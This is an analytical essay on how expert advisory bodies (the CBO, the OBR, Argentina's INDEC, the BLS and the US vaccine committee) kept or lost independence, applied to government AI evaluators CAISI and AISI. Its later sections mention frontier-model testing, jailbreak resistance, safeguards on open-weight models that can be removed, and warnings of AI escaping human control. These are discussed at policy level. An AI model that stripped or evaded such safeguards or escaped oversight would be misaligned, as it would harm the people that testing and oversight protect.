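Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, and the office gave legislators economic estimates that did not come from the White House. The same law limited the president's power to withhold money that Congress had voted to spend. Spending went ahead unless Congress approved the president's proposal to cancel it within 45 days (Joyce, 2024).

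The director of the Congressional Budget Office has almost no job security. The law sets a four-year term but lets either chamber of Congress remove the director by resolution (U.S. Code). It doesn't require a reason, a hearing or the other chamber's agreement. Neither chamber has ever used this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* lists only ten directors since the office opened in 1975.

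The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) earned its reputation through routine work. It estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a congressional committee approves, compares each with the same forecast of costs under existing law, and makes no policy recommendations. Its directors have also tried to appear impartial. When a microphone failed at a Senate hearing in 1994, the Democratic chairman offered the director, Robert Reischauer, a senator's seat on the Democratic side. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CBO Director Fiercely Adheres to Nonpartisan Course* (1994), Reischauer hesitated and pointed out that he could also sit on the Republican side.

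The hearing came just after Reischauer had disappointed the Democrats, who controlled both chambers and the presidency. President Bill Clinton wanted to guarantee health insurance to all Americans, mainly by making employers pay for it, and his administration said this would reduce the federal deficit by about $59 billion by 2000. In February 1994 the CBO estimated that the plan would instead increase the deficit by about $74 billion over that period, although it expected savings later. It also ruled that the compulsory premiums belonged in the federal accounts, which helped opponents portray the plan as a huge expansion of government. Democrats could have removed Reischauer by a vote of either chamber, but they did not try. The plan had failed by September, though insurers' advertising and splits among Democrats had also hurt it.

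Despite his candour, Reischauer did not get another term. Republicans took control of Congress after the November election and chose June O'Neill to replace him. If a party can choose the next director, it has little need to remove the current one. *Impeachment And The CBO*, a late-1990s commentary from the NCPA, a free-market think tank, urged Republicans to choose a director who understood market economics and would restaff the office with "like-minded individuals". But directors from both parties have kept a largely permanent staff, and that staff has probably protected the office's estimates more than any director has.

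The second big test came under Keith Hall, a director whom Republicans had chosen. In March 2017 the CBO estimated that the Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The White House attacked the office's accuracy and could point to a real error, since the CBO had once predicted that about twice as many people would buy insurance through the law's new marketplaces as eventually did. In May the House of Representatives passed a revised bill without waiting for the final estimate, which put the increase at 23 million.

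Some House Republicans then tried to abolish 89 jobs in the CBO's budget analysis division. The House rejected the idea by 309 votes to 116, and legislators who had condemned the office's estimates were among those voting against the cuts. Two days later the Senate rejected a last, narrower repeal bill by 51 votes to 49. The CBO had estimated that the bill would leave 16 million more people uninsured.

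Self-interest explains much of the CBO's independence. Each party expects to be in opposition again and will want reliable estimates of the other's bills. If Congress wrecked the CBO, it would again depend on the president's budget office for numbers, which it set out to escape in 1974. Senate rules also make the estimates hard to do without, because a budget bill can pass with a simple majority only if it meets set targets for its effect on the deficit. The law therefore assigns the office work that legislators need, though its director has hardly any legal security.

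Congress can still dismiss the director. BillTrack50 (2026) lists a House resolution to dismiss the current one, which had a single sponsor and went to the Budget Committee in January 2026. The head of Congress's other watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, serves for fifteen years, but a long term can also protect a president's ally, as it can with central bank governors. Heckman (2026), in *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*, reported that the president had picked a deputy from the White House budget office to lead an agency that had challenged his administration's spending.

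### A statute did not stop the 2022 tax cuts

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic and fiscal forecasts, has much stronger legal protection than any of these three bodies. A 2011 Act gives it the right to see the government's information, lets it choose its own methods and requires it to publish at least two forecasts a year. The Chancellor cannot dismiss its chair without a parliamentary committee's consent. But the Act let the Chancellor decide when the forecasts would come.

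Kwasi Kwarteng used that freedom on 23 September 2022, when he announced tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The cuts were worth about £45 billion a year, and he planned to fund them by borrowing. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day in the job and offered to update it.

In response, the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and Ilzetzki (2024), in *UK Financial Crisis of 2022*, notes that yields on government bonds (gilts) rose at their fastest daily rate since November 1988. Some lenders stopped offering mortgages. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying gilts to steady the market. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later, and the Prime Minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation that week.

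Many observers blamed the missing forecast. *How a blow-up in the gilt market sent shudders through the system*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, called the combination of unfunded tax cuts and no OBR assessment a "powerful sell signal", but argued that Kwarteng's promise of still more tax cuts had done even greater damage.

Later research found another large cause in the pension system. Many company pension schemes had invested through "liability-driven investment" (LDI) funds, which used borrowed money to hold gilts. When gilt prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds had to sell gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, describes how Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker separated this spiral from the effect of the budget. They compared gilts that matured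 at about the same time but that LDI funds held in different amounts. News about taxes and borrowing should affect such gilts almost equally, so any extra fall in the ones the funds held reflects forced selling. They attributed at least half of the fall in prices to forced selling.

Interest rates account for much of the rest. *UK Gilt Yields One Year on from the Mini-Budget* (2023), by the economic research institute NIESR, found that expectations about short-term rates largely drove gilt yields in those weeks. A rise in the term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding a long-term bond, also pushed yields up. If the absence of a forecast raised yields, it most plausibly did so through that premium, by making investors less sure about the public finances.

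None of these studies isolates the effect of the missing forecast, which would be hard to do because investors learned of the tax cuts and the lack of a forecast at the same time. The forced selling is not a fully separate cause, because an initial fall in prices set it off, and doubts about a government that had avoided its own forecaster may have contributed to that fall. The evidence supports the view that bypassing the OBR made a bad week worse, but it does not show that this alone could bring down a chancellor.

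The episode led Parliament to strengthen the OBR's legal position. A 2024 law requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing large, lasting tax or spending changes, and lets the OBR publish one on its own initiative if the Treasury does not ask. Parliament acted only after a government had suffered serious political damage from announcing such changes without an assessment.

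The OBR's next setback came on 26 November 2025, when it accidentally made its full assessment of the budget available online most of an hour before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was due to present her measures. Staff had uploaded the file in advance to a web address that outsiders could guess from earlier ones. An inquiry called this the worst failure in the office's fifteen-year history and found that somebody had also opened the March forecast early. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

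Three days before Hughes left, the OBR published a timeline of the forecasts it had sent to the Treasury. It showed that the public finances had looked healthier in late October than many people had inferred from Reeves's speeches. That put the OBR in dispute with the chancellor in the same week that it had to apologise for the leak. Few people disputed the forecasts, and the law protected Hughes from dismissal, but his position was still uncomfortable after the leak. A similar lapse would do more harm to an AI evaluation body, because developers who grant access voluntarily could stop doing so after a single leak of their secrets.

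### What the survivors had in common

The three weakly protected bodies all served people who opposed one another. Dutch parties use the CPB's figures to bargain, and both American parties use the CBO's to attack each other's bills. In Britain, the Labour opposition promised before the 1997 election to keep the inflation target, so the Bank of England's forecasts would remain useful to whichever side won. This fits Carpenter's view that an agency is safest when its supporters have little else in common.

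These bodies also published numbers often, and events soon showed whether some of them were right. The Bank's forecast of May 1995 looked wrong within months. The most controversial estimates were much harder to check, because Congress never passed the Clinton plan or the 2017 repeal, and no Dutch party ever carries out its whole programme. People had to judge those estimates by how accurate the bodies' routine forecasts had been. AISI's estimate of how fast AI models are improving at cyber tasks could serve the same purpose as those forecasts, since anyone can compare it with the next year's models. A warning that AI may escape human control is harder to check, as the estimates for the unpassed bills were.

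Open methods made the numbers easier to trust and harder to suppress. When other economists know how to do the calculation, a minister who avoids the official version may delay an assessment by only a few hours. NIESR published its own assessment of Kwarteng's measures on the day he announced them. Few outsiders have enough access to an unreleased AI model to evaluate it themselves.

None of the three bodies could block a decision, which probably helped them survive. Clarke could reject the Bank's advice, and the VVD could accept a poverty estimate and keep its policy, without having to discredit anyone. If an AI evaluation body's verdict automatically stopped a release, politicians who disagreed would have a much stronger reason to change the verdict or replace the evaluators.

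These patterns come from bodies that survived, so they are weak evidence that the same features cause survival. If governments had closed twenty-seven of thirty advisory bodies that served rival parties, published often and explained their methods, the remaining three would look just as they do now. Testing whether the features help would require comparing how often bodies with and without them survived, and nobody has assembled the list of bodies needed to do this.

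Hungary's Fiscal Council lost its independence despite having a statute. It began work in 2009 and published independent forecasts and estimates of what new laws would cost. After it criticised the government's budget in 2010, parliament took away its funding, and its staff had to leave. Bos and Teulings concluded that such watchdogs are most useful, and also most vulnerable, when their advice has the most force. The council differed from the CBO in two ways. It had existed for less than two years, so few people had come to rely on it. The governing party had also just won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so it had little reason to think about what it would need in opposition.

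## When did a good reputation fail to protect a body?

Hungary's Fiscal Council was too young to have many defenders. But politicians also interfered with Argentina's statistics institute, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the US government's vaccine advisory committee, which were decades old and respected by experts at home and abroad. A reputation can deter interference or make it damaging for politicians afterwards. In these cases it deterred nobody, and the later consequences ranged from a failed nomination to an international censure that came only after the people responsible had won two elections.

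### Argentina's false inflation figures

By the early 2000s economists regarded INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute, as technically competent. In 2006 President Néstor Kirchner's government was trying to hold down inflation through price agreements with shops and producers. Guillermo Moreno, the official who ran those agreements, wanted to know which shops INDEC sampled. The statistics law kept the list confidential, because an official who knew it could pressure only those shops. Graciela Bevacqua, who directed the consumer price index, refused to give it to him. At the end of January 2007 the government replaced her with an economist close to Moreno, and official inflation soon fell well below private economists' estimates.

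After its 2001 default, Argentina had tied much of its new debt to the official price index, so understating inflation immediately reduced what the government owed its bondholders. A presidential election was also due that October.

Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine doctoral student at Harvard, checked the official figures with software that collected prices from supermarket websites every day. In 2007 his site Inflacion Verdadera ("true inflation") began publishing a food index, using prices from two large Buenos Aires supermarkets and the methods INDEC had followed before the takeover. Online prices might have behaved differently from those in ordinary shops, so in *Online and official price indexes* Cavallo compared online and official indexes in five countries, using prices collected from the largest supermarket in each between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela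 the online index closely matched official inflation, but in Argentina it rose nearly three times as fast as the official index.

*Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo 2021) puts Argentina's average yearly inflation between 2007 and 2011 at 8.5% on the official index and 20.1% on an index of online prices. Goods that cost 100 pesos would cost 139 pesos after four years at the official rate and 208 at the online rate. The error also spread to the poverty rate, because INDEC calculated the poverty line from its own food prices. It counted only 4.7% of the urban population as poor in the first half of 2013, and then stopped publishing the figure.

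The government also punished people who published better numbers, as Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* recounts. In 2011 Moreno's office fined about ten private consultancies, including Bevacqua's, 500,000 pesos each (roughly $120,000). Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then published the average of the private estimates every month.

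Outsiders were slow to react. *The Economist* replaced INDEC's inflation figures with those of Cavallo's company in February 2012. A year later the International Monetary Fund, whose members must supply it with accurate data, issued its first declaration of censure. The IMF (2013) said Argentina had made too little progress in correcting its inflation and GDP figures. The economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained that the IMF punished countries for not following its prescriptions, but he also promised a new national index, according to MercoPress' *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI* (2013). The new index appeared in early 2014 and looked realistic for a few months. For the full year it showed inflation of 24%, while the average that the members of Congress published was above 38%.

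INDEC recovered only after the opposition won the presidency in late 2015. Its new managers stopped publishing the price index while they rebuilt it, and sent users to the figures of Buenos Aires city and San Luis province. The index returned in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November. Cavallo's site stopped its Argentine index in February 2018 to concentrate on other measurements, which suggests that he no longer thought the country needed a rival to INDEC. By that measure, trust took eleven years to return, about two of them after the falsification had ended. That trust may not be secure, because INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 when the government postponed an updated price index he had prepared.

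The people responsible faced consequences late or not at all. Kirchner's wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, won the presidency nine months after the takeover and again in 2011. Moreno kept his post until 2013, and a court gave him a suspended three-year prison sentence over the manipulation in 2024, seventeen years after Bevacqua's removal.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

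The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures American employment and inflation. Each month it asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they employ. It publishes an estimate from the replies it has so far, then revises it as more arrive. On the morning of 1 August 2025 it reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. That afternoon President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed the numbers were rigged to make him look bad. The Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation.

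Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists on the left and the right objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination within two months because too few Republican senators supported it. A career official ran the bureau in the meantime. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist, by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The narrow margin reveals little about Matsumoto because senators voted on dozens of nominees at once. The bureau's reputation did not save McEntarfer's job, but it probably helped stop the president from replacing her with his first choice.

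The bureau's next jobs report is the best evidence that it kept reporting honestly. Five weeks after the dismissal, it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a net loss, the first since 2020. Its staff did this knowing that the commissioner had been dismissed after the last bad report. Career staff compile the estimates and the commissioner sees them only when they are finished, so removing the commissioner did not give the White House control of the numbers.

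Lack of money and staff has probably harmed the data more than the dismissal has. The BLS had a budget of $704 million in 2025, which the administration had proposed cutting before it fired McEntarfer. By then the bureau had stopped collecting prices in three cities to save money. It never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the survey. *Consequences of austerity*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, argues that funding cuts threaten the credibility of the bureau's figures. *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the senior Democrat on a House committee asked in August 2026 for a hearing on staff losses and vacant leadership posts across the statistical agencies. A government can damage a statistics office this way without accusing anyone or causing a scandal.

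Markets reacted less than one might expect. Share prices fell on the day, but the weak jobs report and new tariffs had already pushed them down before Trump announced the dismissal. Investors went on trading on the bureau's figures. Bloom and colleagues looked for a subtler effect in an index of economic policy uncertainty, which counts newspaper articles that use words related to it. They reached their estimate in four steps:

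1. The index averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week after it, a rise of 50%.
2. Some of the rise came from the large revisions to the jobs figures. Using earlier releases, the economists estimated how much a revision of that size usually adds to the index, and removed it. This left a rise of 47%.
3. Other news also worried people that week, including a Federal Reserve governor's resignation on the same day. Only 47 of 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so the economists attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise to the dismissal. That is an increase of about 9%.
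4. Earlier research had estimated how much a rise in the index reduces production. Applying that estimate to one week gave a loss of about $20 billion in output, or $25 for every dollar in the bureau's budget.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the third step. If the economists compare only the coverage of McEntarfer with that of the resigning governor, the dismissal accounts for 70% of the rise and the loss grows to $73 billion. The index also counts news stories, so a much-reported dismissal pushes it up whether or not any business changes its plans. The economists inferred a loss of trust from newspaper coverage rather than asking people whether they trusted the figures. They were also not entirely detached, since one of them, Erica Groshen, ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017. The evidence for some effect is stronger than the evidence for any particular number. The 1 August release had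 only the 28th largest revision of the 482 jobs releases since 1985 that they examined, but the fifth largest rise in uncertainty.

Even a true loss of $20 billion would be a weak deterrent. It comes to about $60 per American, so hardly any voter could notice it or blame the president for it.

### Replacing the vaccine committee

Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, has recommended who should receive which vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency, decides whether to adopt its advice. That decision largely determines insurance coverage. Since 1993, the committee has also determined which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children who might otherwise go without.

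In February 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor, cast a decisive vote to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, as health secretary. Cassidy said Kennedy had promised to keep the recommendations of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, arguing that only a "clean sweep" could restore public confidence in vaccine science. He used the committee's reputation as the reason for replacing it. His appointees weakened the advice on COVID-19 vaccines and ended the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B shot. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

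Medical societies and states responded by publishing their own advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main association of US children's doctors, issued its own schedule and kept recommending the hepatitis B shot for all newborns. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several north-eastern states formed another. Massachusetts required insurers to cover the vaccines its health department recommended. The main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the old list until the end of 2026. Researchers at the University of Minnesota started the Vaccine Integrity Project, which publishes its search methods so that other scientists can check its reviews of the evidence.

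IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes the limits of these substitutes. Only the federal committee can add a vaccine to the free programme for children. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee and called their work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one".

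The AAP and other medical groups also sued. On 16 March 2026 the federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy's choice of "distinctly unqualified" members had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cuts to the childhood schedule. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the administration appealed only against the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October some of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained his authority to impose it.

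The committee had not met between the ruling and that hearing. As a result, the government can't issue new advice, even where doctors need it. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) gives the example of a new flu vaccine that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after it tested well in older adults. Meanwhile, the administration has tried other ways to change vaccine policy. Critics object to the committee's June 2026 charter, which narrows its role in recommending vaccines (CIDRAP, *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*). In August, Trump signed an order calling for doctors to spread childhood shots over separate visits, and Kennedy began recruiting for a different vaccine committee that had last met in 2024 (Roll Call, *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee*, 2026).

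Many Americans now prefer the doctors' associations to the government. The table combines polls reported by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in *Stark Divide*, by Axios (2026), and by CIDRAP in *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA*. The AMA is the American Medical Association.

| Poll | Question | Chose the doctors | Chose the CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
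| Annenberg, February 2026 | Whose advice would you accept if the AAP and the CDC disagreed about hepatitis B shots for newborns? | 42% | 11% |
| Annenberg, February 2026 | Whose advice would you accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed about a vaccine's safety? | 34% | 15% |
| Axios and Ipsos, March 2026 | Do you have more confidence in the AAP or the CDC? | 35% | 8% |

In each poll, many people chose neither side. The rest of the Axios sample had equal confidence in both, had no confidence in either, or did not know.

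Party loyalty explains much of the change. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* describes a poll from Harvard's school of public health. The share of Democrats who trusted the agency's health advice fell from 92% in 2025 to 34% a year later. Trust fell from 77% to 47% among independents and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found a smaller partisan gap in January, when 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the agency for vaccine information. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the partisan shift is uncertain, but both recorded a fall among Democrats. In the Harvard poll, trust in state health departments also fell, from 80% to 66%, although Kennedy does not run them. People who lose trust in one official adviser may become warier of others.

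### Why reputation did not deter them

The immediate penalty was small each time. Argentina's government won an election within a year of taking over INDEC, Trump lost a nominee, and Kennedy went nine months before a court stopped him. The IMF censured Argentina six years after Bevacqua's removal. A politician who cares about each year only 80% as much as the year before would give a penalty six years away about a quarter of its full weight (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

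Most of the damage also fell on people other than the politicians. Bondholders received less than Argentina owed them, and American parents had to work out which vaccine schedule to believe. Such harms restrain politicians only if the harms affect them through votes, money, allies or the courts, though experts often defend an institution by pointing to the harms themselves.

Partisan division mattered most for the vaccine committee. Even in 2025 Republicans trusted the CDC's advice much less than Democrats did, and replacing the experts did not reduce their trust. Kennedy's strongest critics were mostly people whose votes his party did not expect to win. Trump described McEntarfer as an appointee of his Democratic predecessor, Joe Biden, which invited his supporters to see a statistical revision as a partisan act. Division explains much less about Argentina, where people of all parties came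 to doubt INDEC, but the economy was growing quickly in 2007 and voters had other priorities.

Politicians could easily replace the leaders of all three bodies, but the effects on the findings were very different. The BLS commissioner has no hand in the estimates, so the dismissal did not change them. At INDEC, Bevacqua ran the price index itself, so whoever replaced her could change it. The vaccine committee's members vote on the advice, so Kennedy changed the advice by changing the members. AI evaluation bodies could learn from the BLS by having career testers finish each verdict before the director sees it. A new director would then find it hard to influence the process unnoticed, which matters in a body that loses directors as often as the US testing centre has. A minister could still move the testers, as happened at INDEC.

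Outsiders' ability to check findings did little to prevent interference, but it affected how soon the interference had serious consequences. Cavallo needed only a computer and some supermarket websites to measure inflation. The evidence on vaccines is mostly in published journals, so medical societies could issue credible alternatives within months. No private organisation can repeat a monthly survey as large as the bureau's, although payroll companies offer a rough comparison. If the bureau's staff had begun to falsify the jobs numbers, outsiders might have needed a long time to prove it. An AI model is even harder to check if outsiders need its developer's permission to use it, but they can test an open-weight model themselves, much as Cavallo could collect prices.

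These three cases can't show how often reputation fails, since they became famous because it failed. A minister who considered dismissing a respected statistician but decided against it would probably leave no trace. The cases do show that a long and good record is not always enough to prevent interference.

### Was it the law that failed?

All three bodies had some legal protection, but it was too weak for these cases to count against statutes as much as against reputations. Argentina's statistics law protected the confidentiality of the shops and households that supplied data, but the government could choose and remove INDEC's managers. The US commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term by law "unless sooner removed", and the law does not require a reason for removal. The vaccine committee's members also had fixed terms, but the health secretary could end them early. The law that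 Murphy applied concerns how a secretary fills such a committee.

The cases combine good reputations with weak laws, so they provide little evidence about strong legal protection. An established AI evaluation body would be in the same position if governments changed nothing else. In Argentina, even the narrow confidentiality law failed when the officials who should have enforced it wanted the list of shops. This fits the finding that a statute depends on the rule of law.

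The vaccine case suggests that law and reputation work better together. The committee's reputation brought it defenders with the money and expertise to sue, and the advisory committee law gave them an argument that a judge could act on. Murphy could then cancel the new committee's votes and restore the childhood schedule, which the loss of public trust had not done. McEntarfer's supporters had no comparable law.

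But Murphy's order did not bring back the 17 experts, and blocking their successors left the committee without enough members to issue advice. The administration argues that it cannot rebuild the committee while new appointees might face the same challenge. Critics reply that appointing qualified people would solve the problem. The health department is accepting nominations until 31 December 2026, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups that sued, is encouraging its members to apply.

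## How have the US and UK government evaluators fared without legal protection?

The vaccine committee's defenders could rely on a statute in court, but no statute establishes either of the two best-known government AI evaluators, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. Both date from November 2023. The British one grew out of a meeting in Downing Street that year between Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace had surprised even them. Joe Biden's administration announced its own institute the same week as Sunak's, and the leading American companies agreed to share details of their models with it.

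Both institutes started out dealing with the same few companies, with no power to compel them and no track record. Three years later their positions are very different, and legal protection can't explain why, since neither has any.

### How the White House sidelined the American centre

Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. Its testing seems to have continued much as before. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the centre who said it was still doing the work it had done since the Biden years. Many people rate its staff among the best technical experts in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and now heads the centre's AI safety work.

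In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Earlier in the year the government had designated the company a supply chain risk. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* explains that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Burns had no time to deliver a verdict, so he cannot have been removed for one. Later candidates could still conclude that a past employer might disqualify them, and many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

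In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements for the centre to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. The agreements may have stayed in force, but outsiders who do not know which tests a centre has planned cannot notice when a report is never published.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order gives the central tasks to other agencies, according to a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026). Three officials must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks: the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects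 civilian networks. They also set the threshold above which the order covers a model. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments.

A week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The centre could still test models and share its results inside the government.

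Its results had little influence there. In June the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, was reportedly briefed on its technical abilities. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to reopen access.

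Nobody outside the government can say whether this was an override, because the testers' findings are not public. If the testers thought the models alarming, the controls followed their advice and the reopening may not have. If they thought the risk manageable, the reopening followed their advice and the controls may not have.

Fall resigned in July, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. In the autumn the centre was renamed CAISSI, a name that includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. On 8 November ABC News, citing two former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

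### What the centre has published since June

ABC News's further claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is not quite right, as NIST's list of the centre's work shows. The table gives the assessments of named models, including two from late 2024 that the centre's predecessor carried out jointly with AISI.

| Published | Models assessed | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Anthropic and OpenAI (US) |
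| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek (China) |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
| August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the news of the pause. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is nevertheless dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) put it online on 17 July. Officials must have made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the order within six weeks. Since then the centre has also announced a joint exercise with AISI and issued two documents on good practice. One covers preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. The other, a draft open for comment until February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from an AI model's help. Both titles now use the president's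 term, "super intelligence" or "SI".

Public assessments of American models had stopped well before June. With the possible exception of the joint exercise, every model the centre has publicly assessed since it was renamed in 2025 has been Chinese. The order seems to have prolonged a gap that was already a year old.

The centre looks candid about the models it may discuss. A White House that prizes American leadership is unlikely to have requested its findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It found the model about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about level at cyber tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 also appeared harder to jailbreak (talk out of its safety rules) than other Chinese open-weight models, though the centre cautioned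 that anyone running it on their own computers could get round the safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The American estimate for GLM-5.2 falls at the lower end of the British range. The institutes can check each other's results in this way because both can download the model. If an official tampered with one report, the other might contradict it.

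The centre's reports on Chinese models mention American ones mainly for comparison. Readers learn that GLM-5.2 is about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, but not what the centre thinks of Opus 4.6's safeguards. In Pei's model, dishonest sellers had to erase their bad records. Officials don't need to erase anything if they can choose which models the public hears about. Someone who judged the centre only by its published reports would find careful work and no sign of interference.

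### The arguments for secrecy and for closeness

According to the *Journal*, the pause came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had shared this concern, and at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations so they could look for security flaws. A detailed public report on what such a model can do might show attackers where to start. Classified tests can also draw on what the NSA knows about real attacks, and developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. Ted Budd, the Republican senator from North Carolina whose letter describes the executive order, objected to the silence but accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable.

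The centre's later publications do not fit this reasoning well. A report on a model like GLM-5.2 might help attackers most, since they can download the model and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness before the report appears. Fear of misuse would justify delaying reports on American models or leaving out details, but it does not explain why the centre published reports on Chinese ones. Commercial confidentiality may explain more. Companies that share an unreleased model expect discretion, and an administration competing with China has little wish to publicise faults in American products. The joint reports of 2024 suggest, though, that developers can tolerate publication.

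Closeness to the White House might bring the centre prominence and money, and the case for it is stronger than the critics allow. In June the people deciding what to do about Mythos saw little need for the centre's testers, and regular contact might have made the testers harder to ignore. AISI's influence also depends on its closeness to the head of government.

The White House could have had that contact without keeping the verdicts from the public. When only officials see a verdict, the people best placed to override it are the only ones who know it exists. In the earlier inequality, *v*, the chance that the verdict becomes known, falls to the chance of a leak. The informality makes matters worse, because a request passed on in conversation leaves no document for Congress to ask for or a court to read, as a written order to report to the White House would. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the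 Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, told ABC News that she hoped non-partisan or bipartisan experts would make the policy. It will be hard to tell from outside whether such experts still do.

### Who objected, and what Congress has done

On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Three weeks later, the centre resumed publication with an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, though the letter may have had nothing to do with that.

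OpenAI had called for the centre to be stronger only a week before the *Journal*'s story. A developer may have its own reasons for wanting this, since it would probably rather deal with one expert office than with several security agencies, and a favourable government test is good publicity. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In October the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds urged a more comprehensive approach to AI safety in a letter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. By November the White House had still not answered specific questions from ABC News about the centre.

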